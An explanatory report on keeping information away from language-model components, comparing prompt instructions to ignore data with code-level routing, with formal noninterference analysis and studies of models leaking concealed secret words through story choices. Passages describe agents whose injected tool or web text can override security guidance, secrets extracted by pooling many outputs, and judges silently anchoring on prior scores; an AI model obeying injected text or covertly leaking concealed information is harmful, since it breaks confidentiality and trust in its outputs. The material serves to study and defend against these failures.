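# Prompt instructions and code-level routing as ways to isolate information between language-model components

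## Telling a model to ignore information and keeping the information from it

Products built on a large language model often call it several times in a single job. One call might draft a report, another score the draft, a third rewrite it and a fourth score the rewrite. The builder may need one call to work without information that another has. For example, the call that scores the rewrite should not rely on the first score, and a call that answers one customer should not use another customer's file.

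Builders try to isolate information from a model in two ways. With a prompt-level instruction, they leave the information in the model's input and add a sentence telling the model not to use or reveal it. With code-level routing, they write the surrounding program so that the information never enters the input. People call both methods "isolation", although the model still receives the information in the first.

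### What a model reads

In each call, a model works only from what it learned in training and the text it receives, called the context. The context contains the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier replies if the program includes them.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the program sends the full conversation with every request. A chatbot seems to remember last week's question because code included it in the new request. The program can also insert replies that the model never wrote. OpenAI also calls each request "independent and stateless", but developers can choose to store the conversation on its servers. A reference to the stored conversation, or to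 the previous response, then adds the earlier turns to the new request. One parameter therefore determines whether a call starts blank or with a long history that a programmer looking at the new message would not see. With some reasoning models, the history can include encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, which the program passes along but cannot read.

Something therefore has to decide what each call receives. In this report, the orchestrator is whatever picks the next component to run and assembles its context. A component is one model call, or a series of calls with its own message history, that has a defined job in the larger system.

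The orchestrator may be ordinary code or a language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Multi Agent* shows a function, written in the institute's Inspect framework for testing models, that runs a planner, a searcher and a writer in a fixed order. OpenAI offers a mode in which a language model acts as a root agent and creates subagents while it works. OpenAI includes a message, which the developer cannot remove, telling the root agent that it can "decide how much context you want to propagate to your sub-agents". The root agent therefore chooses anew on each run what information its subagents receive.

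### A report that two components score

In a small example system, component A scores a report from 0 to 5. After the report is revised, component B must score the new version without considering A's score.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) point out that in real pipelines a judge's score can persist in the context of the next judging call, for instance as a metadata tag on a revision, even though people assume the second judgment is independent of the first. In their experiment, they added a short block to the judge's prompt with an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a prior score. They drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark of 4.0, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

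The two ways of keeping B off A's score look like this in outline:

```
score_A  = call_model(rubric + report)
revision = revise(report)

# Version 1: prompt-level instruction
def context_for_B(rubric, revision, score_A):
    return (rubric + revision
            + "Prior score: " + score_A
            + "Disregard prior scores.")

# Version 2: code-level routing
def context_for_B(rubric, revision):
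    return rubric + revision
```

Hardly anyone writes Version 1 on purpose, since it makes little sense to supply a number and then ask the model to disregard it. Usually, B continues a conversation that already contains A's score, or a template prints every field of a record, and someone notices the problem and adds the instruction to ignore the score.

In Version 2, the function has no parameter for the score. A programmer can see this in the function's first line and confirm it by printing the context before the call. (The outline also keeps the score from whoever revises the report. A reviser who had seen it might leave a trace of it in the revision, which would pass it on to B.) In Version 1, the context contains the score on every run, and whether the model uses it depends on how the model responds to the last sentence.

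Telling a model to ignore information may well work. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) describes a system whose context held both emotional material and a directive to ignore it. The paper acknowledges that trained models follow instructions far more reliably than chance, but argues that a directive in the same context can reduce the material's influence on the output without any architectural guarantee of eliminating it.

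### Disclosure, influence and access

Saying that B is isolated from A's score can mean three things. The weakest claim is that B does not disclose the score, so nobody could recognise it in B's output. A stronger claim is that the score does not influence B. A model picks its words partly at random, and the same context can yield 3.4 on one run and 3.6 on the next, so influence has to mean that a different score from A would have changed the probabilities of B's outputs. The strongest claim is that B has no access to the score, because the score is not in B's context.

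Suppose A gave the report 2.1, and B, running under Version 1, returns 3.4 with a paragraph about thin sourcing and no mention of an earlier judge. Without a prior score in the context, B would usually have returned 3.8. A's score has lowered B's, but nobody could tell from the output, which reads like any other review. Detecting the effect requires running B many times with the score present and many times without it, then comparing the results. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting.

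A component can also have access to information that has little or no influence on its output. If B only had to copy the date from the report's title page, a prior score elsewhere in its context would hardly ever change the answer. One of the eight models in that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, came close to this even when scoring. Adding the prior-score block to its context moved its average score by 0.009 points on the five-point scale, well within the margin of error. But an average can stay the same while the spread of scores around it changes, so this result shows only that the block had little effect on the model's average for those texts.

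The implications run in one direction. If nothing about the score reaches B, it cannot influence B, and if it does not influence B's output, the output cannot give it away except by a lucky guess. Neither step works in reverse. (Noninterference and conditional independence are the exact forms of "does not influence".)

Information can influence one part of a model's output without influencing another. B might write that the earlier judge gave 2.1 and that this played no part in its own score, then return the same number it would have returned without seeing the 2.1. Mentioning the earlier score does no harm if the next step in the pipeline reads only B's number.

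Software for human reviewers has the same ambiguity. Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, hides other reviewers' scores until a reviewer has entered their own. Its documentation describes this as "a display rule in review mode, not an access control boundary", because the scores stay visible in the columns of the logs. Reviewers can easily look there, so the review is blind only if they choose not to.

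Which failure matters depends on what the separation is for. When it is for privacy, the obvious harm is disclosure, as when a support assistant has another customer's medical note in its context and prints it. Influence can also do harm, though more slowly. If the assistant never mentions the note but keeps steering the conversation toward back pain, an attentive reader can infer a good deal about the note's contents.

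An evaluation is spoiled when outside information influences its result. In *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (2026), written for the tool company LangChain, Bengre and Curme argue that a software component that checks another's work should judge the work itself and not start from the diagnosis of the agent that commissioned it. A judge can mention the old score and still do its job if the score doesn't influence it, but a judge that drifts toward the old score without mentioning it has failed and left no sign of the failure.

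Security requires control over access because an attacker is trying to make the model misbehave. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied four open-source agents that run on users' own machines with access to files and accounts. The researchers treat the model as entirely untrusted, much as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email, and require protections to hold even after an attacker has manipulated the model. The agents' configuration files contain written security guidance, but only the model interprets it, so later text can override it. A component's record of keeping a password secret during ordinary requests is little evidence that it will do so during a hostile one.

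Text from a stranger's web page also should not steer a component that can send email. All four agents put trusted and untrusted material into one context. They add each tool's result to a list of messages that the model rereads at every step, and Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt in any of the four to keep one tool's output from the next tool.

### Two role names in one conversation

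Giving model calls different names, such as "writer" and "reviewer", does not make them separate components. If the "reviewer" call is the writer's message history with a new instruction at the end, it includes everything the writer was given, so the two calls are one component.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) analyzes a workflow in which every agent runs on the same underlying model. Its first proposition is that a single model can replace the agents without changing the probability distribution of the transcripts, provided that it holds one conversation, swaps in the appropriate role instruction at each step, and has the same visible context and randomness settings. Starting separate instances therefore changes nothing under those conditions, so a second instance has to see something different to be useful as a second judge.

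Labels within a conversation do not isolate its parts from each other either. Chat formats tag each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and builders add their own headings and delimiters. *LLM context is composed without scoping*, a design note, compares these to naming conventions in a programming language that has no modules. They help, but every piece of text remains visible to every other piece. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how much the tags matter, using probes that estimate from a model's internal state how strongly it registers a given word as part of its own reasoning. Passages written in the style of reasoning scored 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% inside tags that marked the text as the user's. If the official tags have so little effect compared with writing style, a heading such as "for component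 A only" offers only weak isolation.

The terms "agent" and "subagent" also don't specify what information a model call receives. Inspect, OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit in which one agent can hand a conversation to another), Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and LangChain's Deep Agents each support both sharing earlier context with a call and withholding it (UK AISI; OpenAI; Bengre and Curme; Anthropic, *Create custom subagents*).

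| Framework | New agent sees the conversation | New agent sees less |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Handoff: the message history, minus system messages | Agent used as a tool: one input string |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Handoff: the entire previous conversation | Handoff with an input filter: whatever the filter returns |
| Claude Code | Fork: the full history, with the same system prompt and tools | Ordinary subagent: its own system prompt, a task message and usually some project files |
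| Deep Agents | "Fork" mode: the supervisor's whole state | "Isolated" mode: the task description |

The defaults differ. Deep Agents isolates information unless configured otherwise, the OpenAI toolkit passes everything on unless the developer supplies a filter, and recent versions of Claude Code let the model start forks on its own.

When the orchestrator is a model, a subagent that starts with a fresh context can still receive information it was not supposed to see. In Claude Code, the main model has read the whole conversation and writes the task message for each subagent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests asking for "a subagent that does not see our previous discussion" when an unbiased review matters. An ordinary subagent started this way does not receive the discussion. But the main model could still include "the first review gave this a 2.1" in the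 task message, and no rule in the code prevents it from giving the subagent the score this way.

Much of what these frameworks call isolation is meant to save space in the main conversation by keeping out a subagent's search results and intermediate reasoning. B needs the opposite protection, with information from the main conversation kept out of its own context. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish three uses of a fresh context, which can keep a reviewer from defending its own earlier choices, remove irrelevant material, or focus a call on one role. A system built to save space may not improve a reviewer's judgment.

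### Why builders use instructions anyway

Anyone who can edit the prompt can add an instruction in a minute, see whether the output improves, and take it out again, while changing the routing means changing the program.

Separate contexts also have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that each subagent consumes tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and puts another layer between the developer and the work. It recommends a single conversation for small tasks and for chains in which each step needs the full output of the previous one. Bengre and Curme add that an isolated subagent may have to reread files that the supervisor has already read, whereas a fork can reuse the earlier processing. People also often want earlier parts of a context to influence later ones. A user who asks for a more formal tone early in a conversation expects later answers to follow it, without anyone writing code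 to carry the setting along.

Routing is hardest when a model needs the information for another part of its task. Suppose B must also check whether the revision addressed A's objections, which requires A's comments and perhaps A's score. The builder can split the work into one call that scores the revision without A's review and another that compares the revision with that review.

Some tasks are hard to split between components because one component needs to see the information it is told to ignore. *The judge gets flattered first*, a blog post by johnsonjamesk, describes a hiring exercise in which a candidate plays a customer success manager and a model plays a client who is about to leave. A judge reads the dialogue and has instructions to score only the candidate. The client asks outright for a credit and a written plan, and the candidate promises both. It is hard to say how much of that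 good answer is the candidate's own, and the client's lines may well affect the score. Without those lines, though, the judge would see only the promise and have to guess at the complaint and request behind it.

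## Noninterference and conditional independence, and why a prompt cannot establish them

A's score influences B if a different score would have changed the probabilities of B's outputs. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formalized this idea for computer security in *Security Policies and Security Models*, to help prove that groups sharing a machine were isolated from each other. They called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

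Under their formal test, the first group does not interfere with the second if, for every sequence of commands that the users might enter, removing the first group's commands leaves the second group's output unchanged. In one of their examples, the commands create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, the machine always reports to that user that F does not exist, whatever anyone has done since.

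### Noninterference for a system that makes random choices

Goguen and Meseguer's machine always gives the same output for the same input. A language model doesn't, so the definition has to compare probabilities. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, rewrote the 1982 condition as an equation between probabilities, which for a deterministic machine can only be 0 or 1. Gray (1992) then carried noninterference over to systems that make random choices. For component B, the condition is:

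```
P(Y = y | x, s) = P(Y = y | x, s')

for every output y, every input x, and every pair of scores s, s'
```

Y is what the observer sees of B's output, x is everything B is supposed to read (the rubric and the revision), and s is A's score. The equation also covers deleting the score if "no score" is a possible value of s.

The equation must hold for every x and every pair of scores, so it fails if scores of 2.1 and 4.6 lead to different acceptance probabilities on even one report. A single run cannot show this failure, because the equation compares what B would do under two different scores.

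In *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, Gray and Syverson (1998) define a system as secure if an observer already knows the probability of each output before receiving it. Suppose B accepts a certain revision with probability 0.55 whatever A said. Someone who knows the model and the revision could have worked out the 0.55 in advance, so they learn nothing about what A said from an acceptance. If the probability is 0.50 after a low score from A and 0.60 after a high one, B's verdict gives evidence about the score. Gray and Syverson call their condition an ideal, and say that real systems are too complex to meet it fully and still do their work.

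### Conditional independence

Noninterference describes how B responds to its inputs, so it needs no assumption about how often A gives each score. Conditional independence describes how often things occur together, for instance in a log of past cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition. B's output Y and A's score S are independent given X if

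```
P(y, s | x) = P(y | x) × P(s | x)
```

or equivalently, wherever the score s can occur, if P(y | x, s) = P(y | x). Someone who knows the revision then gains nothing, when predicting B's verdict, from also learning A's score. In the terminology of causal modelling, X "screens off" S from Y.

Conditioning on X is necessary because two judges who never communicate will still tend to agree. Both give high marks to good reports, so across a whole log A's score predicts B's. In McLean's example from computer auditing, a system writes each value to a secret audit file before it allows an ordinary file to take that value. The secret file then predicts the ordinary one perfectly, but no secret has leaked, because the audit file doesn't cause the ordinary file's value. McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

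If noninterference holds, conditional independence usually follows. P(y | x) is an average of P(y | x, s) over A's possible scores s, so if P(y | x, s) is the same for every s, it equals P(y | x). This holds for any distribution of A's scores, as long as nothing else connects A's score with B's random draws.

Inferring noninterference from conditional independence requires the score to vary in the data. If A gave every logged report a 2.1, B's output is trivially independent of the score in that log, even if B would closely follow any other score.

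Outputs can also be statistically dependent when neither influences the other. Suppose a program uses one random number to seed both A's call and B's. Changing A's output would not affect B, but A's output helps predict B's because both were generated from the same random number. Gray and Syverson accordingly report that probabilistic noninterference is strictly weaker than a conditional-independence condition, which requires the observer's next output to be independent of the whole secret history given what the observer has already seen.

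Outputs Y1 and Y2, from A and B, are conditionally independent given x when P(y1, y2 | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x). Builders want this because it makes agreement between the outputs informative. Suppose A and B are judges that would each wrongly accept a particular bad report 20% of the time. If their verdicts are independent given the report, both accept it 4% of the time. If B copies A, both accept it 20% of the time, and the second judge adds nothing. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *DarkForest* that agreement within a group of agents may reflect imitation once later agents have read earlier answers. Their system therefore collects every answer before any agent sees another's.

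### Separate calls and a shared context

Whether two calls meet this condition depends on what each receives. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a probability distribution over responses. The software then samples a response from that distribution.

Take separate calls first. Let x be the rubric, the original report and the revision, and suppose that whoever revised the report had not seen A's score. Code builds A's context from x, and builds B's context from x. Write w for the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and u1 and u2 for the two random draws:

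```
Y1 = model(context_A(x), w, u1)
Y2 = model(context_B(x), w, u2)
```

Once x and the weights w are fixed, Y1 depends only on the random draw u1, and Y2 only on u2. If u1 and u2 are independent, so are Y1 and Y2, and P(y1, y2 | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x). This holds whatever the weights are, so it applies even to a model that would closely follow prior scores if they were in its input.

The equation holds only if the weights stay fixed. If a provider switches between two versions of a model during the day, the style of A's reply can hint at which version will answer as B. The equation can hold even when both calls make the same mistake on the same report, as calls to the same model often do.

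In a shared context, B's call continues the conversation that contains A's reply. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe each new response as a sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the entire conversation up to that point. Let i be the instruction to disregard prior scores, added after A has replied. Then

```
P(y1, y2 | x, i) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1, i)
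```

The outputs are independent only if the last factor, P(y2 | x, i, y1), has the same value for every y1, and we cannot determine from the equation whether it does. The instruction i is just another condition alongside y1. A stricter instruction would change i and might bring the values for different y1 much closer together, but the factor would still be conditioned on y1. With separate calls, the corresponding factor is P(y2 | x), which does not include y1.

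Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents has two commands that illustrate the difference. The command `clear` empties the conversation, while `fork` copies it, runs some calls on the copy, and then discards the copy. One example program sets up a conversation about British postcodes and forks it three times to extract postcodes from three addresses. None of the three answers can affect the others, so they are independent given the shared opening. But each fork starts with everything said before it, so forking after A's reply would give B the score.

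Causal diagrams show the same contrast. An arrow from A's score to B's output means that B's output can depend on the score. Code-level routing removes the arrow, and if nothing else connects the two, independence follows from the structure of the diagram. An instruction leaves the arrow in place. The *Causal Models* entry notes that variables joined by arrows can still be independent if the model's parameters are "just so", for example when the effects along two paths cancel exactly. In linear models, such parameter values have measure zero, so parameters picked at random from a continuous range would hit them with probability zero. Language models aren't linear, so that theorem doesn't cover them, but a similar result exists for their internal states.

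### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that no wording can establish independence starts from the premise that a model can use every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) when it computes the next one. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it. The formula for the weights always gives positive numbers, so an instruction can make the weight on A's score very small but, in exact arithmetic, never zero.

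A positive attention weight might still make no difference if other effects cancelled it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens in the internal state at the last token, which alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If training starts from random parameters and uses standard methods, then any two different prompts lead to different last-token states with probability one. The proof treats the difference between the two states as a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a single choice of parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility.

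The researchers also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts that produced the same state. Given the internal states at every position, their algorithm recovered the exact input text. So a prompt containing "Prior score: 2.1" and one containing "Prior score: 4.6" produce different states even when both end with "Disregard prior scores."

The instruction is itself made of tokens, which the model processes with the same weights as the rest of the context. A language model has no mechanism that finds the score and removes it on command, the way an interpreter deletes a variable. Developers train models to follow such instructions, and the models often do, but their compliance can vary with everything else in the context. Goguen and Meseguer insisted on separating a security policy, which states what a system must satisfy, from the system itself. "Disregard prior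 scores" states a policy, and someone still has to check whether the system satisfies it.

Together, the premises imply that the instruction's effect depends on the model's weights and the rest of the context, so compliance has to be measured for each model and each kind of input. They don't imply that instructions fail, but a good result on one model may not carry over to another model or to the next version of the same one.

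The weakest step is the one from internal states to outputs. Different states can lead to nearly the same probabilities, and hardware rounding can erase any remaining difference. If the software always picks the most probable token, a small shift in probabilities usually doesn't change which token it picks. The influence on the visible output is therefore zero or close to it for many inputs, but the definition must hold for every input.

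### A model trained to be exactly invariant

A reasonable objection is that a developer could train B until prior scores had no effect. The definitions allow this. Nikolaou and colleagues show that ordinary training will not make the internal states identical, but B's verdict could still be exactly invariant. One can also construct an invariant model by hand, such as one that accepts everything, although that model would be useless.

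It is hard to know that a particular model has this property. A single report on which the acceptance rate clearly changes with the score is enough to refute invariance, but establishing it by testing would require trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A model could ignore prior scores in every text that anyone has tried and still follow them when the report contains some unusual phrase.

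Sampling can support a weaker claim. If a tester drew 1,000 reports at random from those B will see in use, and could detect any influence of the score, then finding none would show with 95% confidence that the score matters for fewer than about 0.3% of such reports. This may be enough for a judge that scores ordinary reports. The bound does not cover a report that an attacker wrote to find an exception.

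A developer could instead prove invariance from the weights, or add a mask to the model's software so that B's reply cannot use the score's tokens, either directly or through later tokens computed from them. The mask would guarantee invariance without testing, provided the score also had a fixed length, since a longer score would shift the position of everything after it. This guarantee would come from code, as it does with routing.

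### How much a small influence reveals, and how many runs it takes to find

Suppose B runs with A's score in its context and an instruction to ignore it, and accepts a borderline revision with probability 0.50 after a low score and 0.60 after a high one. If low and high scores are equally likely, the information that one verdict carries about the score is the uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. Write h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Then

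```
h(0.55) − ½ [h(0.50) + h(0.60)] = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits
```

A single verdict provides less than a hundredth of the one bit needed to know for certain whether the score was low or high. An observer who guesses "high" after an acceptance and "low" after a rejection is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

Information about the score accumulates if B gives many verdicts with the same score in its context. Fairoze and colleagues describe an observer's best strategy: multiply the probabilities of all the responses under each possible secret, and choose the secret with the larger product. For B, this amounts to counting acceptances and guessing "high" if they make up more than about 55% of the verdicts. The observer is right about 84% of the time with 100 verdicts and about 98% with 400. A hundred verdicts carry about half a bit in total, less than 100 times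 the 0.0073 bits from a single verdict, because later verdicts partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. Fairoze and colleagues used this kind of accumulation to recover secrets from models that refused to disclose them.

The gap in acceptance rates is a much better measure of the harm to fair scoring than bits are. If the rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 10 more of every 100 borderline revisions pass because of a number that had nothing to do with their quality.

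To measure that gap, a tester runs B repeatedly on the same revision, with a low score in one set of runs (one "arm" of the experiment) and a high score in the other. The usual formula gives the number of runs per arm needed to detect a gap between rates p1 and p2 with 80% probability (the test's power), while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
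```

| Acceptance rate after low and high score | Information per verdict | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.0073 bits | about 385 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.0018 bits | about 1,560 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.00007 bits | about 39,000 |
| 0.50 and 0.501 | 0.0000007 bits | about 3.9 million |

Making the gap ten times smaller makes the experiment a hundred times larger. With 100 runs per arm, a tester would detect even the ten-point gap only about 30% of the time. (Average scores on a five-point scale, which Kapetanovic and colleagues compared, can reveal an effect with fewer runs than accept-or-reject verdicts.)

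A test that finds no difference still leaves a range of possible differences. If two arms of 385 runs each come out at exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from −7 to +7 percentage points. More runs narrow the interval, but no number of runs shrinks it to zero.

These figures are for one revision. Testing 1,000 revisions separately would take 770,000 calls, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about 50 would appear to show an influence even if there were none. Pooling the revisions takes far fewer calls but only measures the average gap. If a high prior score makes B more lenient on half the revisions and harsher on the other half, the average could be zero even though the score affects every verdict.

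### Using logs in place of an experiment

Running B again costs money, so a team might prefer to look for influence in its existing logs by checking whether A's score predicts B's verdict after accounting for the revision. This is a test of conditional independence, which Shah and Peters proved to be untestable without further assumptions in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). For continuous quantities, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every independent case will detect any given dependence at most 5% of the time, no better than raising alarms at random. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that for every dependent case, there is an independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

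A weaker requirement is that a test only has to reach the right false-alarm rate eventually, as the data for each independent case grows. Such tests can have real power against many kinds of dependence. However, *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that for each such test there is some dependent case that it detects hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, however much data it receives.

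Sutherland also lists exceptions, and two of them apply here. If the conditioning variable is discrete, as text is, a tester can group the cases by revision and look for dependence within each group. This rarely helps, because most revisions appear in a log only once, which leaves nothing to compare within their groups. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves that testing remains intrinsically hard when the same value is very unlikely to recur.

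The more useful exception applies when experimenters know how one of the variables was assigned. If a tester chooses the prior score by coin flip and inserts it into B's context, reliable tests exist even for small samples, and any fixed gap will show up with enough runs. The sample sizes in the table are for this kind of experiment.

### When the score shaped the revision

Suppose code keeps A's score out of B's context, but the reviser saw it. After a low score, the reviser produces a thorough rewrite 80% of the time and a light edit otherwise. After a high score, thorough rewrites happen only 40% of the time. B accepts the thorough version with probability 0.70 and the light one with probability 0.30. Then

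```
P(accept | low score)  = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62
P(accept | high score) = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46
```

B's verdict depends on A's score, even though B never saw it. The revision determines whether the acceptance probability is 0.70 or 0.30, and also knowing the score would not change that probability. The verdict is therefore conditionally independent of the score given the revision, so noninterference holds if x is the revision and fails if x is only the original report.

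Which version matters depends on why the builder separated A from B. The arrangement is enough for an evaluator who wants B to judge the text it is given, because a thorough rewrite does make the revision better. If A's score is confidential, the arrangement is worse than the leaky prompt, because each verdict reveals about 0.019 bits about the score, more than twice the earlier 0.0073. The builder would also have to keep the score from the reviser.

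The logs in this case can also lead a team to conclude wrongly that B had access to the score. If they record only whether a rewrite was "thorough" or "light", and not its full text, the score may still predict B's verdict within each category, perhaps because thorough rewrites after very low scores tend to be the best ones. The *Causal Models* entry warns that a coarse version of a variable may fail to screen off what the full variable would.

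### When the program keeps only agreements

Suppose A and B judge the same borderline report in separate calls, and each accepts it with probability 0.50, independently of the other. The program keeps the cases where they agree and sends the rest to a person. Before this step, knowing that A accepted doesn't help predict B's verdict. Among the cases the program keeps, B's verdict always matches A's. Even if the program also kept one in five of the disagreements, B would have accepted in 83% of the kept cases where A accepted.

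In a causal diagram, arrows run from both verdicts into the decision to keep the case, which makes the decision a collider. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can make independent causes dependent. A team that examined only the retained cases would see near-perfect agreement and might suspect that B had read A's verdict, or take the agreement as strong confirmation that both judges were right. To tell whether the judges are independent, the team has to log the discarded cases too.

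The selection step can also leak A's verdict. It runs in ordinary code that reads both verdicts, and someone who receives only B's retained outputs can infer exactly what A decided in each case. Noninterference holds for B's call, which A's verdict does not affect, but it fails for the whole program because this observer sees a retained acceptance half the time when A accepts the report and never when A rejects it.

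## What happens when a model is told to conceal something in its context

An instruction can't guarantee that a secret has no influence on a model's output, but it might make the influence too small to matter. Two 2026 studies measured how much influence remains. Models had to keep a word secret while writing stories in one study, and a number secret while answering ordinary requests in the other. The models didn't state the secret outright, but a reader could often work it out.

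### A secret word and a short story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a word in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The 15 words included concrete nouns such as "violin", abstract ones such as "patience" and bland ones such as "invoice". None of the seven models' stories contained the secret word.

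Another call to the same model then acted as the reader. It received two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was, say, "violin". A reader that learned nothing from the text would be right half the time. Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders because some models favour one position. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time when it saw only one order.

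Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right story 78% of the time. The clues were often obvious. When its secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens above the Atlantic. In a harder test, the reader saw a single story and had up to 20 guesses at the word.

| Model | Right story, "don't reveal" | Right story, "actively hide" | Word named in 20 guesses, "don't reveal" |
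|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

Readers matched Opus's stories to the word in its prompt 78% of the time whether or not the prompt told it to conceal the word, so the instruction made no measurable difference. The instruction did help other models conceal their words. Without it, readers matched the stories of Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 to their words 97% to 100% of the time. With it, the rate fell by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4.

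The signal is in the text, and models other than the one that wrote it can read it. Opus read DeepSeek's stories with 87% accuracy, better than DeepSeek itself did.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret. A score below 50% can also indicate a leak, because a reader who is reliably wrong could be reliably right by reversing every answer. Holtzman and West count both models as leaking in this way. Their significance tests overstate the evidence, because the 420 trials for each model come from only 15 stories (105 pairs, in two orders, with each word as the target). Even if the stories had nothing to do with the secrets, the "bracket" story might happen to be the least bracket-like of the 15, and the reader would then fail every trial about "bracket". GPT-5.4 did score 0% on "bracket", and 100% on "entropy". This kind of chance typically moves a model's overall score by about 8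 points, so it could easily produce 42% or 45% but is unlikely to produce 78%.

However, GPT-5.4 also scored 41% and 33% on two other sets of 15 words, and three low scores are harder to attribute to chance than one. Other models couldn't identify the word from its stories either, with Opus scoring 43% and DeepSeek 50%. The instruction probably removed most of GPT-5.4's leak and left a slight tendency to steer away from the word. When Holtzman and West moved the secret from the system prompt to the user's message, GPT-5.4's score rose to 56% and DeepSeek's to 94%.

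### Writing away from the secret

A stronger instruction was to write about something completely unrelated and avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. Most scores then fell far below 50%. Opus's stories resembled their secrets less than a story about some other word would. When hiding "patience", for example, it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour.

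Reversing the reader's answers gives an accuracy of 75% for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. The strongest instruction therefore turned the stories that had been hardest to match into the easiest. DeepSeek was the exception, at close to 50%.

Exploiting this requires knowing that the writer had the stronger instruction, because the reader has to reverse its answers. A hint to look for conspicuous absences raised Opus to 60% and Grok to 70%, but most of the others stayed below 50%. The stronger instruction also made the word itself harder to guess, and readers with 20 guesses named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. The instruction is therefore useful protection against someone with no idea what the secret might be, but much less useful against someone choosing between two candidates.

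Avoidance can also show up across several outputs. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who read all 15 could find that secret by noticing the missing lighthouse.

### Jokes, essays and larger models

Short jokes did not reveal the secret word, with scores from 46% to 55%, because models tend to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret is. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. For the other four, it told a library joke that it also told when it had no secret.

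Leakage depends less on the length of the text than on how much the model can choose. Jokes with a long setup, at about 450 words, revealed the secret 72% of the time for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long, but only Llama's clearly leaked the secret (71%), apparently through its choice of topic. When the secret was "violin", Llama wrote an essay praising live music.

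Larger models leaked more within the two families that Holtzman and West tested. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion version reached 84%. Gemma 3 went from 59% at 4 billion to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep attending to the system prompt through a long text and can write a wider range of stories, which gives a secret more room to influence the story. A builder who tests a concealment instruction on a small, cheap model may therefore miss a leak in the larger production model.

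### Decoy words

Holtzman and West also tried giving the model a second word, a decoy, to focus on instead. For Llama, detection of the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while readers identified the decoy 71% of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, it fell by 16 to 19 points. For Sonnet, the decoy did not shift the leak away from the real word.

When readers guessed freely in 75 of these trials, they named the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in one trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept at a time. With numbers this small, the two would fail to overlap by chance about one time in five.

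A decoy is easy to try, and it does no harm if a reader discovers it. But it is still a prompt-level instruction, and its effect ranged from almost complete to none across the models.

### Why irrelevant words show up at all

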